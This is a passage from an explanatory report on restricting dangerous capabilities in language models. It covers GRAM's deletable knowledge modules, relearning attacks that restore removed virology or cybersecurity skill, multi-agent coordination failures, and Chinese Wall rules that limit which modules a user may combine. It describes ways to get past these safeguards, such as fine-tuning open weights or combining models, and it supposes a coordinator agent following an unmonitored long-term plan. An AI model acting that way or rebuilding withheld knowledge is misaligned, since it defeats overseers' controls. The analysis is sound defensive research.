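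When restricted stories never updated the core, the model had a ratio of 0.90 on general stories, 0.88 on restricted topics whose module was on, and 0.69 on topics whose module was off. When they always updated the core, the three ratios rose to 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89. The core had learned from more text, and the model was better in all three cases, including on the topics it was supposed to lose. After a relearning test, the ratio on those topics reached 0.97, so deleting the modules had almost no lasting effect.

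The other setting is the probability that a general story switches on a module, and both extremes caused problems. At 0, the core scored 0.98 on general stories alone but only 0.87 with a module on, because the modules had never processed general text and disrupted the core's processing. At 1, the core came to depend on the modules, and its score without them fell to 0.79. Between 0.4 and 0.8, it scored about 0.93 with or without a module. But more practice on general text made the modules less specialised, and the score on retained topics fell from 1.05 to 0.92 as the probability rose from 0 to 1.

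Roland and colleagues recommend moderate values for both: 0.3 to 0.5 for updates to the core, and 0.2 to 0.5 for random modules.

### Children's stories

Their first full comparison used two million computer-generated stories on 48 topics and models with 26 million parameters. Four topics had their own modules: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. The researchers compared GRAM with five alternatives:

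- Filtering, with one model trained on the other 44 topics and four more that each added one restricted topic.
- LoRA branches, in which a model trains on the 44 topics and is then frozen, and each restricted topic gets its own adapter.
- Full branches, in which each restricted topic gets its own copy of the filtered model, and all the copy's parameters can change.
- MaxEnt, a post-hoc unlearning method that pushes a finished model towards uniform guessing on the forget data.
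- DEMix, which has a separate expert for each domain but no shared core.

The table gives average compute ratios. "Retained" refers to restricted topics that a version is meant to keep, and "removed" to those it is meant to lose.

| Method | General | Retained | Removed | Removed, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
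| LoRA branches | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full branches | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM was very close to filtering on every measure. DEMix did badly on all of them. Roland and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared core, which means each expert has to learn basic language separately. The branched models were worse on the removed topics, as intended, but also on general stories. All the branches shared the compute of one ordinary run, which left less for the general stage. Part of their apparent success at removal therefore comes from being weaker models.

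The GRAM model was given a story about a boy called Samuel who hears a whirring sound before dawn. It wrote about a small alien with big round eyes when its alien module was on, and about tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off. Removal had little effect on some topics. Even the filtered model that had never trained on stories about bygone eras scored 0.90 on them, presumably because it had learned nearly everything it needed from other stories.

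The researchers also increased the number of topics with modules from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of restricted text the same. General scores and scores on retained topics stayed at about 0.9. Scores on removed topics stayed between 0.65 and 0.74, rising modestly as each module got less text.

### Four specialist domains

The more realistic test used 800-million-parameter models and 16 billion tokens of educational web text, code and general scientific papers. The restricted domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each. Every model could learn how papers are laid out from the general data, so the scores should mostly reflect the subject matter.

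The figures below, from the project page by Roland and colleagues, are averages over five capability profiles: general text alone, and general text plus one of the four restricted domains. The costs are for producing all five profiles, relative to producing one ordinary model.

| Method | General | Retained | Removed | Removed, after relearning | Training compute | Parameters stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
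| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 5× | 5× |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 1× | about 1.25× |
| LoRA branches | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 1× | about 1.25× |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 1× | 5× |

Roland and colleagues say full branches performed similarly to filtering at this size. The branches used the same training compute as GRAM, but the developer has to store a whole model for each profile.

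MaxEnt had the lowest score on removed domains until the relearning test, in which training on half a million tokens from each domain restored most of what it had suppressed. GRAM relearned far less, though slightly more than filtering. Its score rose by 0.09, compared with 0.05 for both filtering and LoRA.

The retained column is unfair to filtering, which appears there to preserve restricted domains less well than GRAM does. At this size, every method except the baseline grouped batches into updates in a way that made the models worse at rare domains. In a check at 200 million parameters, an ordinary model trained on all the data with this grouping scored only 0.76 on retained domains, while the same model with the baseline's grouping scored 1.00. Roland and colleagues compensated for this in GRAM by drawing restricted text three or four times as often, but they report no such adjustment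 for filtering.

More surprisingly, removing the modules left GRAM almost as bad at the removed domains as models that had never trained on them, even though the core had also trained on data from those domains. If training draws each virology paper about three times and updates the core half the time, the core learns from about one and a half passes through the virology collection. Absorption could explain the result, since the virology module is on whenever the core learns from labelled virology, but Roland and colleagues haven't tested that explanation directly.

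In an earlier conference abstract by Roland and colleagues, a version of GRAM preserved capabilities better than LoRA. In the final paper, which used a better mix of data to train the adapters, the two methods performed about equally. Using adapters as GRAM's modules also made little difference in 100-million-parameter models, so the methods differ in when and how the extra parameters are trained, not in their shape.

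LoRA has a clear advantage for isolation because its base model never trains on text labelled as restricted. This makes it a better choice when a contract forbids any influence on the shared model. But adapters are well suited to a small amount of restricted text and a single pass through it, and they might run out of capacity with much larger specialist collections.

### Sixteen profiles from one run

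GRAM lets a developer switch each of its four modules on or off after training, so one run can supply all 16 profiles. Filtering requires the developer to choose which documents to leave out before training, so five profiles take five runs.

This only works if modules can operate together, but in this experiment GRAM never had more than one module on at a time during training. Roland and colleagues tested the most demanding case, with all four on.

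| Text | GRAM, virology on | GRAM, all on | LoRA, virology on | LoRA, all on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Virology | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Lisp | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

GRAM's modules worked together well. Roland and colleagues say that enabling several of them doesn't degrade performance. That slightly overstates the result, since the general score fell by 0.06, but the drop is close to the margin of error. The LoRA adapters clearly interfered with one another, and the model got much worse at general text with all four attached.

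Roland and colleagues don't know why. One possibility is that each adapter is trained separately to correct the same frozen model. If the virology and nuclear adapters both learn to correct how it handles scientific papers, attaching both applies the correction twice. GRAM's core, by contrast, was at least trained with random modules switched on. The difference doesn't matter to a developer whose customers each need only one restricted domain, but it would matter to a laboratory working on both virology and cybersecurity.

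At this size, Roland and colleagues report scores for six of the sixteen profiles: the core alone, each module alone, and all four modules together. Results for pairs and groups of three would be useful too.

The table also shows that removal was uneven, which the average of 0.49 for the three removed domains hides. With only virology on, the model could barely predict Lisp, but it predicted cybersecurity papers as well as the baseline had three-quarters of the way through training. Leakage from restricted data probably isn't the main cause, because the LoRA model had a similar pattern and its base had never trained on any of the three domains. Ordinary code and scientific papers must have taught both models much of what they needed for cybersecurity. More careful module design can't fix that, and filtering has the same problem.

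A module can also be partly on. As the multiplier on the virology module's output rose from 0 to 1, the model's performance on virology improved steadily and its general performance did not change.

### When half the labels are missing

All these results assume that every document has the right label. In another experiment with 400-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data. For filtering and LoRA, they treated unlabelled text as general text, so the shared model learned from any restricted papers in it. For GRAM, they switched on and updated the core and all four modules whenever a batch had no label.

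| Method | General | Removed | Removed, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LoRA branches | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

GRAM removed much more of the restricted domains than filtering did, with a small loss on general text. Roland and colleagues attribute this to absorption, which SGTM also relies on. In the relearning test, however, GRAM's lead over filtering shrank from 0.25 to 0.09, so much of the extra removal was only suppression. The remaining lead is still useful if a developer has poor labels.

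The researchers also had to shrink each module to an eighth of its usual size to get good results here. They tested only the version with every module deleted, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a small module, trained partly on unlabelled text, would work well enough for a virology laboratory that needed to use it.

The missing labels were also random, as in the SGTM experiments, so GRAM's advantage may be smaller with a real classifier's systematic mistakes.

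### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes and increased the training data with model size. Restricted text stayed at 1 per cent of the general data. The comparison used the profile that keeps virology and removes cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp.

| Parameters | Filtering, removed | GRAM, removed | Filtering, after relearning | GRAM, after relearning |
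|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM's scores stayed close to those of filtering throughout, and LoRA scored slightly lower than both on removed domains. The gap between scores on retained and removed domains widened with model size. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language from any domain, while a larger one has already learned those and gains more from the specialist content.

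Although the ratio falls with scale, Roland and colleagues acknowledge that larger models are better in absolute terms at the removed domains. The 5-billion-parameter baseline used roughly 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest one, so 0.42 of its compute is still far more than the smallest baseline used. If a task becomes dangerous at a fixed level of skill, a large enough model could reach that level even with the module deleted.

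The relearning scores are also less reassuring than they look, because the attack always used about half a million tokens from each domain. That was equivalent to 22 per cent of the domain's text in the smallest model's training data, but only 0.2 per cent in the largest model's. Some of the improvement in larger models therefore comes from a relatively weaker attack. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover part of the capability even from a filtered model.

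Each method was run only once at 2 billion parameters and once at 5 billion. GRAM's largest model had an oddly high ratio of 1.51 on virology, far above the all-data baseline. Roland and colleagues trace this to the batch-grouping problem. They had fixed the problem for the largest models but still gave GRAM the extra restricted text that had compensated for it, so the model was trained on too much virology text. With a normal amount, they would expect a ratio close to those for filtering (1.01) and LoRA (1.05). This is plausible, because in the 200-million-parameter check the same fix raised GRAM's retained score from 0.75 to 1.11 without any extra text. They haven't repeated the 5-billion-parameter run to confirm it.

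### What GRAM would need before release

Every GRAM model so far has only been pretrained. A commercial model would then learn to follow instructions, refuse some requests and perhaps use tools. Roland and colleagues list how to do this as an open problem. If instruction training included virology questions and updated the shared parameters, it could put virology knowledge into the core. If the training ran with the modules off, the laboratory's version might follow instructions less well once the modules were back on. BAR, the method for joining separately trained experts, had to unfreeze shared parameters during these stages, which suggests that simply freezing the core won't work.

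The experiments also measured only loss. Nobody has tested whether deleting the virology module stops a model from helping with a dangerous task, or whether keeping it makes the model useful to a virologist. Anthropic is not sure it will ever use GRAM in a production model.

AE Studio is more confident. In its August press release, *AE Studio Research Cited by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei as a Promising Method for Making Open-Weights AI Models Safer* (2026), the company promotes GRAM as a way to delete dangerous modules before publishing a model. Chief executive Judd Rosenblatt says there that the released model "behaved as if it never learned that information", even under simulated attack. That is roughly right for the average scores at 800 million parameters, but the attack used half a million tokens per domain, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use as many as they can find.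 Amodei himself said only that there "may be promising methods" of this kind.

No independent group appears to have published a replication by early October 2026, and there has been little public criticism. One reader of the forum post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could keep learning after release or work out the missing knowledge. One reply was that it would, because a user would have to supply huge amounts of virology in the prompt, which is expensive and which the developer could detect. This is a reasonable answer for a model that runs on the developer's servers, but it doesn't help with an open-weight model, where nobody monitors the prompts, or with a model that can derive the knowledge from the general science left in its core.

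## One general model or a system of specialists

A single question can draw on several training domains. A hospital pharmacist may ask whether a new painkiller is safe for patients who already take a common blood-pressure drug. The answer depends on the chemistry of the two drugs, which published papers describe, and on what has happened to the hospital's own patients, which only its confidential records show. If the hospital keeps these domains in separate models, it needs a way to combine them to answer the question. A single network can combine them token by token, as in FlexOlmo, or by switching on two modules together, as in GRAM. Separate models normally have to pass text to one another, which loses some information.

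### One question, three systems

Suppose that 400 of the hospital's patients have taken both drugs and 12 of them fainted. That is 3 per cent, about normal for their age. But 9 of the 60 patients with weak kidneys fainted, or 15 per cent, compared with only 3 of the other 340. The (invented) explanation is that the body removes the painkiller through the kidneys, and a build-up of it strengthens the blood-pressure drug. So the combination is fine for most patients but dangerous for those with weak kidneys.

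A single model trained on both domains has all the information it needs, though it may have to write out its reasoning to connect information from the two. It wouldn't reliably count 400 records from memory, so a real hospital would probably let it query a database. The main problem is that the hospital may not have permission to let patient records influence a shared model, in which case this option isn't available.

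When a router picks one specialist, as in Apple's split models, the answer uses nothing from the other domain. The chemistry model would warn of a possible interaction without any data on whether patients had come to harm. The records model would report a fainting rate of 3 per cent without flagging it as unusual. Either answer could seem complete, and because the pharmacist gets only one, they never see a disagreement that might have prompted a second look.

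A coordinator is a further model that divides up the question, queries both specialists and writes the final answer. It can answer this question correctly, but only with two rounds of queries. In the first round, it queries the records model on whether patients on both drugs faint more often. The reply is unlikely to mention kidneys, because only the chemistry makes them relevant. The chemistry model's reply does mention them, so the coordinator then has to query the records model again for the fainting rate by kidney function. If it stops after one round, it will probably reach a wrong conclusion, even though both replies are accurate.

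An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, often using tools such as a search engine. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single agent keeps one continuous record of its findings, whereas several agents have to compress theirs into messages. This compression removes details like the kidney figures.

After one round, the replies also seem to conflict, because the chemistry model's is a warning and the records model's is reassuring. A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two specialists, so the coordinator has to decide. It may have less knowledge of either subject than the specialists, and it may judge the answers by how they are written. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models conflicting texts in the prompt. The models preferred claims from governments and newspapers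 to claims from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible claim could reverse the preference. A long-winded reply from one specialist might sway a coordinator in the same way. For drug safety, it would be better to show the pharmacist both replies and the reasons for them.

### When training documents contradict each other

The disagreement can also start in the training data, as with the old and revised drug dosages, which a model tends to repeat in the 70:30 proportion found in its documents. The truth might have an advantage, because correct documents agree with one another while errors are scattered. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small transformers on 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The errors were random in one version, while in the other every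 incorrect solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

Comparing the correct answer with a single wrong one would be misleading. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest among ten wrong answers, each gets 0.05, and the correct answer wins easily even though the model is only copying the frequencies in its data. Krestnikov therefore adds up all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

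share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrongᵢ)]

A model that copies frequencies scores 50 per cent. Against random errors, the model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0 per cent, and the smaller ones showed no preference for the truth. None of them scored above 50 per cent against the consistent false rule. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern, scoring about 55 to 57 per cent against random errors and 49 to 51 per cent against the false rule.

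The model preferred the false rule in 72 per cent of pairs when the rule appeared in 60 per cent of the documents instead of half, and in 90 per cent of pairs when it appeared in 80 per cent of them.

This preprint has a single author and withdraws several claims from its first version. It also reports that a consistent false rule of a different kind did lose slightly to the truth, which Krestnikov can't explain. Still, the main result is a problem for the hospital, because an outdated guideline is consistent and textbooks and leaflets repeat it for years, so training may well favour it over a newer guideline with less text behind it.

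Such a conflict is also hard to repair afterwards. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) further trained four existing models on biographies of invented people, 1,000 of whom had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as where the person studied. In GPT-2 XL, the conflict showed up only in the last eight or so layers. In the earlier layers, the model's confidence grew as much as that of a model trained without the contradictions.

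Pham and colleagues then copied activations from the consistent model into the conflicted one, one attention layer at a time. Copying the most effective layer switched the answer in 21.4 to 66.5 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The range was lower, at 14.1 to 42.5 per cent, when the contradictions were about real subjects.

Two specialists, each trained on one guideline, would each give a clear answer, and anyone who consulted both would see the contradiction. That is better than one model that gives the old dosage most of the time without warning. But the developer has to put the conflicting guidelines in separate models. Both are medical documents, so separating chemistry from patient records would leave them in the same model. Even with one model for each guideline, the coordinator would need a way to identify which was current.

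### Labelling the source instead

A developer who can sort documents by source and date could simply write those details at the top of each one. Without labels, the lowest average loss on the dosage is

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61

If the label shows which guideline a document follows, the loss can fall to zero, so training rewards the model for learning the connection between label and guideline. But when a question has no label, the model returns to probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

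Ordinary pretraining text has no source labels, according to *The SMeL Test* (2025), so models have to tell sources apart mainly by style. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, added each document's web domain to its text for the first 90 per cent of training, then used plain text. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained on 160 billion tokens, matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

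The labels also gave some control over the finished model. On one set of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9 per cent when the prompt began with a trivia site's address and 53.6 per cent when it began with 4chan's. Scrambled web addresses also worked as labels, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels mainly help the model group documents by source. A model needs to group documents this way to keep two guidelines apart, but these tests don't show whether it would keep them apart.

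There are reasons to doubt that labels would keep the two dosages apart. Gao and colleagues needed a final stage of training on plain text because a model trained only with labels did worse when the labels were missing. In the hospital's case, that stage would show the model both dosages again with nothing to distinguish them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial languages, found that training with labels helped models interpret longer prompts but made them worse at interpreting short ones, and a pharmacist's question is likely to be short.

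Models may also absorb a claim despite its label. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that supported a false claim, for example that people normally bake cakes at 450°F. Every document began with the same tag, yet the model used the claim in ordinary tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. Claims that contradicted basic science were easier to dislodge.

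*Ars Technica* reported a similar result in *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*. Models accepted false claims even when the training documents repeatedly denied them or appeared to come from an unreliable source. With specific corrections, the average belief rate across six claims was still 39.9 per cent.

The dosage case is more favourable to labels in one respect. Slocum and colleagues didn't set the tagged documents against rival documents on the same subject with a different tag, so learning what the tag meant would have done little to help the model predict the text. With two labelled guidelines, the label would help it predict which dosage a document gives. Labels add almost nothing to the cost of training, so a developer with contradictory data should try them before building separate models. A developer could test them by training a model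 on both guidelines with their sources and dates, then asking about the dosage with and without a label. Labels aren't a safe way to manage drug dosages until someone has run that test at a realistic scale.

### What coordination costs

More evidence on the drawbacks of coordination comes from systems that divide work rather than training data. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams of up to four, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the tools and prompts the same and matched the limits on total steps. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In centralized teams, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. In decentralized teams, the members debated with one another. Hybrid teams had both a coordinator and debate between members.

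The table gives the single agents' average success rate and the relative change with two kinds of team.

| Task | Single agent | Centralized team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
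| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Averaged over all the tasks and types of team, the change was −0.3 per cent. Teams did well in finance because one agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news, and the coordinator could combine their findings. Planning in Minecraft, a building game, was different because each step depended on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, though only the crafting was necessary.

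The drug question starts out like the finance tasks, since the specialists can look up the chemistry and the fainting rate separately. It then becomes sequential, because there is no reason to ask about kidneys until the chemistry model's output is available. A coordinator that treats the question as two parallel jobs will miss the answer.

Some of the headline findings are weaker than they sound. Kim and colleagues estimate, from the text the agents produced, that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. But independent teams failed on 63.0 per cent of tasks and single agents on 53.4 per cent, so the teams' failure rate was about 1.2 times that of single agents.

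The paper also suggests that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The software and Minecraft results fit this threshold, but others don't. Single agents were well below it on web searches and command-line tasks, yet centralized teams gained almost nothing on the searches and did much worse on the command-line tasks. Decentralized teams gained 5.6 per cent on office tasks, even though single agents were well above the threshold there. Whether a task divides into independent parts seems to be a better guide to whether a team will help.

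Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict how well each system would do. It explained 37.3 per cent of the variation in held-out results, barely more than the 36.0 per cent explained by a version that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. The formula was more useful for predicting which arrangement would do best, and was right in 87 per cent of held-out cases.

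Coordination also used a lot of extra computation. Kim and colleagues put the overhead at 58 per cent for independent teams, 285 per cent for centralized ones and 515 per cent for hybrids. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied teams of agents that build web applications and found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total tokens kept rising as teams grew beyond that.

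In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues examined seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that Cemri and colleagues often found little improvement over a single agent. In one breakdown, about 42 per cent of the failures came from poor specifications or system design, such as unclear roles, and 37 per cent from agents misunderstanding one another or failing to pass on information. The rest came from problems with checking the work or from stopping at the wrong time. Cemri and colleagues found that better prompts weren't enough to fix these problems.

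A coordinator that lets its specialists debate may also lose the right answer after one of them has found it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,211 failed discussions on subjects that included medicine and finance. Many failures emerged only after the agents had seen one another's replies. Agents agreed too early, ignored dissent or dropped a correct minority answer. Because the sample contained only failures, it can't show how often debate helps. The findings do suggest that the coordinator should collect each specialist's answer before letting the specialists see one another's, and should record any disagreement.

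This evidence covers only the overhead of coordination. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the agents in a team didn't have separate training data, so a team had little knowledge that a single agent lacked. The hospital's specialists would be trained on separate data, and the chemistry model alone couldn't answer the pharmacist's question. The hospital may therefore find a coordinator worthwhile even for tasks on which these teams did badly. But models with different knowledge may misunderstand one another more often than copies of the same model do.

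### Drexler's case for services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes the best-known case for building very capable AI from many parts. Drexler objects that most earlier work imagined superintelligence as a single rational agent, modelled on idealised human decision-makers. He proposes Comprehensive AI Services, a growing collection of systems that perform particular tasks, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Because one of those tasks is developing new services, the collection can become general, and AI research can speed itself up, without any one system that improves itself and pursues its own goals.

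The safety argument is that each service has a limited job and limited time and resources to do it. People can test services individually and use some to check others. Drexler doesn't rule out agents, but regards them as one kind of product the collection of services can supply.

His proposal limits tasks more than knowledge. He argues that a system with broad knowledge of the world can still perform a narrow task, such as translation, safely. Many of his services could run on the same general model, so his argument gives little direct support for keeping training data apart. Isolation would add a different protection by limiting what a service could do if it strayed from its task or someone misused it.

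One argument against specialists is that an integrated system will be more capable. The Minecraft results support this for work in which each step depends on the last, and Kim and colleagues cite research by Gao and others in which the advantage of teams shrank as models improved. Specialists also need much of the same broad training as a general model, so they save less than they seem to. But the finance results point the other way, and a single model can't be trained on all the data when the law forbids pooling it.

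Another objection is that competition will favour agents even if services are safer. Gwern Branwen had already argued this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). In his view, a system that acts for itself and chooses what to learn from will be more intelligent and more valuable than one that only advises people. A firm that makes its system wait for human approval at every step would then lose to a competitor that doesn't. The argument is most persuasive for open-ended goals. A bounded service can design a drug or plan a delivery route, but an owner who wants software to make money in any way it can find is asking for an agent.

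The strength of that pressure may depend on how lumpy AI progress is, the question in the title of Robin Hanson's response to Drexler, *How lumpy AI services?* (2019). If progress comes in many small pieces from many firms, a market of specialists can keep up with any single system. If it comes in a few large lumps, the owner of one could move ahead before the specialists caught up.

Even if every part is bounded, the system may still act as one agent. In a centralized team, the coordinator sets the subtasks, keeps the results and decides when to stop. If the owner gives the coordinator an open-ended goal and lets it run for months, the system can follow a long-term plan that no specialist has. Testing the specialists separately wouldn't reveal this. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a system can fail in different ways from its members,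 and that an agent needs retesting after any update. This makes replacing one specialist at a time less convenient.

Drexler answers that nobody needs to build such an agent to get the benefits of advanced AI, and that if someone does, it will probably appear in a world that already has very powerful services. This is reassuring only if people use those services to keep the agent in check. The hospital also still has a practical problem, because limiting what each specialist knows does little to limit a coordinator that can consult all of them.

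## Who may use which combination of capabilities

If a hospital lets a pharmacist query both its chemistry model and its records model, the pharmacist can combine the answers with or without a coordinator. The same is true of anyone allowed to switch on two of GRAM's modules. Separate training limits the information each model or module can provide, but it offers no protection unless someone also controls which ones each person can use together.

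Under least privilege, an old rule in computer security, each person or program gets only the access that its work requires. A virologist, for example, gets the virology module and no others. Military systems use a related idea, need-to-know, in which each person has a list of the categories of information they may read.

A list of who may use which module works badly when the danger comes from combining modules. A virologist might have a good reason to use the virology module this year and the cybersecurity module next year. Each request looks reasonable to whoever approves it, but after the second approval the virologist will have used both.

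### The Chinese Wall policy

Financial firms face the same problem with confidential information. An analyst who knows one oil company's secret plans shouldn't advise its competitor. The barrier that prevents this is called a Chinese Wall. Brewer and Nash defined it mathematically in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989).

"The Chinese Wall Security Policy" groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. An analyst can start with any company's files, but after that can't read the files of any other company in the same class. In the paper's example, an analyst who has read Oil Company A's files can still read a bank's files but not Oil Company B's.

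To enforce this, the computer records who has opened what. It lets a user open a new file r only if, for every file c that the user has already opened,

x_c ≠ x_r or y_c = y_r

where x is a file's conflict class and y is the company it concerns. The new file must belong either to a different class or to the same company.

Brewer and Nash show why a need-to-know list can't determine which combinations of data a person may access. Suppose an analyst falls ill and a manager wants a colleague to take over the client. The colleague's list shows what they may read now, but not whether they have ever read a competitor's files. Without that history, the manager can't tell whether the change is safe.

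### From sixteen profiles to twelve

GRAM's four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, give 16 capability profiles. Suppose the developer decides that nobody may have virology and cybersecurity together. Four profiles contain both, because the other two modules can each be on or off, so 12 remain:

| Virology and cybersecurity | Choices for the other two modules | Profiles |
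|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 4 |
| Virology only | 4 | 4 |
| Cybersecurity only | 4 | 4 |
| Both (forbidden) | 4 | 0 |

In general, if the developer sorts the modules into conflict classes of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, a user can take at most one module from each class, and the number of permitted profiles is

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)…

Here the classes have sizes 2, 1 and 1, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 profiles. If all four modules conflicted with one another, there would be only five: the core alone, and the core with one of the four modules.

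Conflict classes can forbid too much. Suppose virology is dangerous when combined with either cybersecurity or nuclear physics, but those two are harmless together. Putting all three in one class also forbids the harmless pair and leaves eight permitted profiles, while listing the two dangerous pairs separately leaves ten. Brewer and Nash didn't need to list pairs separately because companies in the same industry all compete with one another, but a developer of AI models probably would.

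### One person, several sessions

A rule that checks only the current profile does not stop a user from combining incompatible domains over time. A user can use virology on Monday and cybersecurity on Tuesday, each under a permitted profile, and keep the answers from both. The developer therefore has to apply the rule to the user's whole history. A new user can choose any of the 12 profiles, but after one virology session the user can no longer choose the four that include cybersecurity, which leaves eight.

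Brewer and Nash also insist that the rule should apply to the person, whatever software they use. If the computer kept a separate history for each program, a user could read one oil company's files in one program and its competitor's in another. For AI systems, the history therefore has to cover all of a person's accounts and any agents working for them. If a coordinator queries two specialists, its owner should count as having used both.

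Two people can also get around the rule by working together. In Brewer and Nash's example, one analyst may read Oil Company A's files and a bank's, while another may read Oil Company B's and the same bank's. If the first copies Oil Company A's secrets into the bank's files, the second can read them there. Brewer and Nash would prevent this by barring anyone who can read one company's confidential files from writing to another company's files. This would severely restrict a research team, and it can't stop two people from telling each other what they have read.

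The wall also creates a staffing problem. If a conflict class contains five companies, a firm needs at least five analysts to cover them, and more if two analysts choose the same company. A laboratory that needed both virology and cybersecurity would have to assign them to different people, and the developer would have to trust the laboratory to keep those people's work separate. Banks had a stronger reason to comply than a laboratory would, because the British rules had the force of law when Brewer and Nash wrote.

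Another difference between a file and a module is that an analyst who opens a file can read all of it, while someone using a virology module sees only the answers to their questions. It would be absurd to lose access to the cybersecurity module permanently after asking one question about flu vaccines. A developer could apply the restriction only after a certain amount of use, but that threshold would be hard to choose. Letting the restriction expire makes little sense, because people keep what they have learned.

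No single developer can see a person's full history of model use, because the person may also use other companies' models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe by itself. A Chinese Wall inside one company does not remove this risk unless companies share records about their users, which would raise serious privacy problems.

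### Will capable models fill the gap themselves?

Brewer and Nash let everyone read sanitized information, which disguises the company it came from, and assume that nobody can infer the secrets from it. The general text in a model's core is similar, since every user gets it. But a capable model may be able to recover the missing subject, either by reasoning from general science or by learning it from text that a user supplies. If so, deleting the virology module would become less effective as models improved.

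A commenter on the forum post by Roland and colleagues replied that the objection applies equally to filtering. The commenter defended both methods because supplied text is costly to process and the developer can monitor it.

The cost of supplying text in a prompt would deter few serious attackers. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, according to Anthropic, so reading a text as long as GRAM's 40-million-token virology collection once would cost about $400, if a prompt could hold it. A user who has already found the right document needs far less text, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well from a single abstract. The limits on prompt length and the difficulty of learning a whole field from a prompt are probably bigger obstacles than the price.

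Monitoring is the stronger part of the reply, but it fails for models whose weights are openly released. Users can also fine-tune those models on the missing material, and they have to pay for that training only once.

When a model reasons from general knowledge, the prompt contains no suspicious text, so the developer would have to check the model's reasoning and its answer. Siddiqui and colleagues think controls on the deployed system are the best defence against a model recombining general knowledge in this way. For open-weight models, whose users can remove those controls, they think the best defence is controlling the training data. Neither defence therefore works against an open-weight model that can rebuild the missing knowledge.

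How much missing knowledge a model can rebuild depends on the subject. It may be able to derive a theorem from other mathematics, but it could not work out from chemistry that 15 per cent of a hospital's patients with weak kidneys fainted, because someone had to observe that. Dangerous knowledge that comes from years of experiments should be harder to re-derive than knowledge that follows from textbook principles, though nobody has measured this for the domains that developers most want to restrict.

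The reply also leaves out models that keep learning after release. If such a model updated its shared parameters from conversations with a vetted virology laboratory, public users could gain access to what it learned. To prevent this, the developer would have to route those updates into the virology module, as in the original training.

### Access to Anthropic's models

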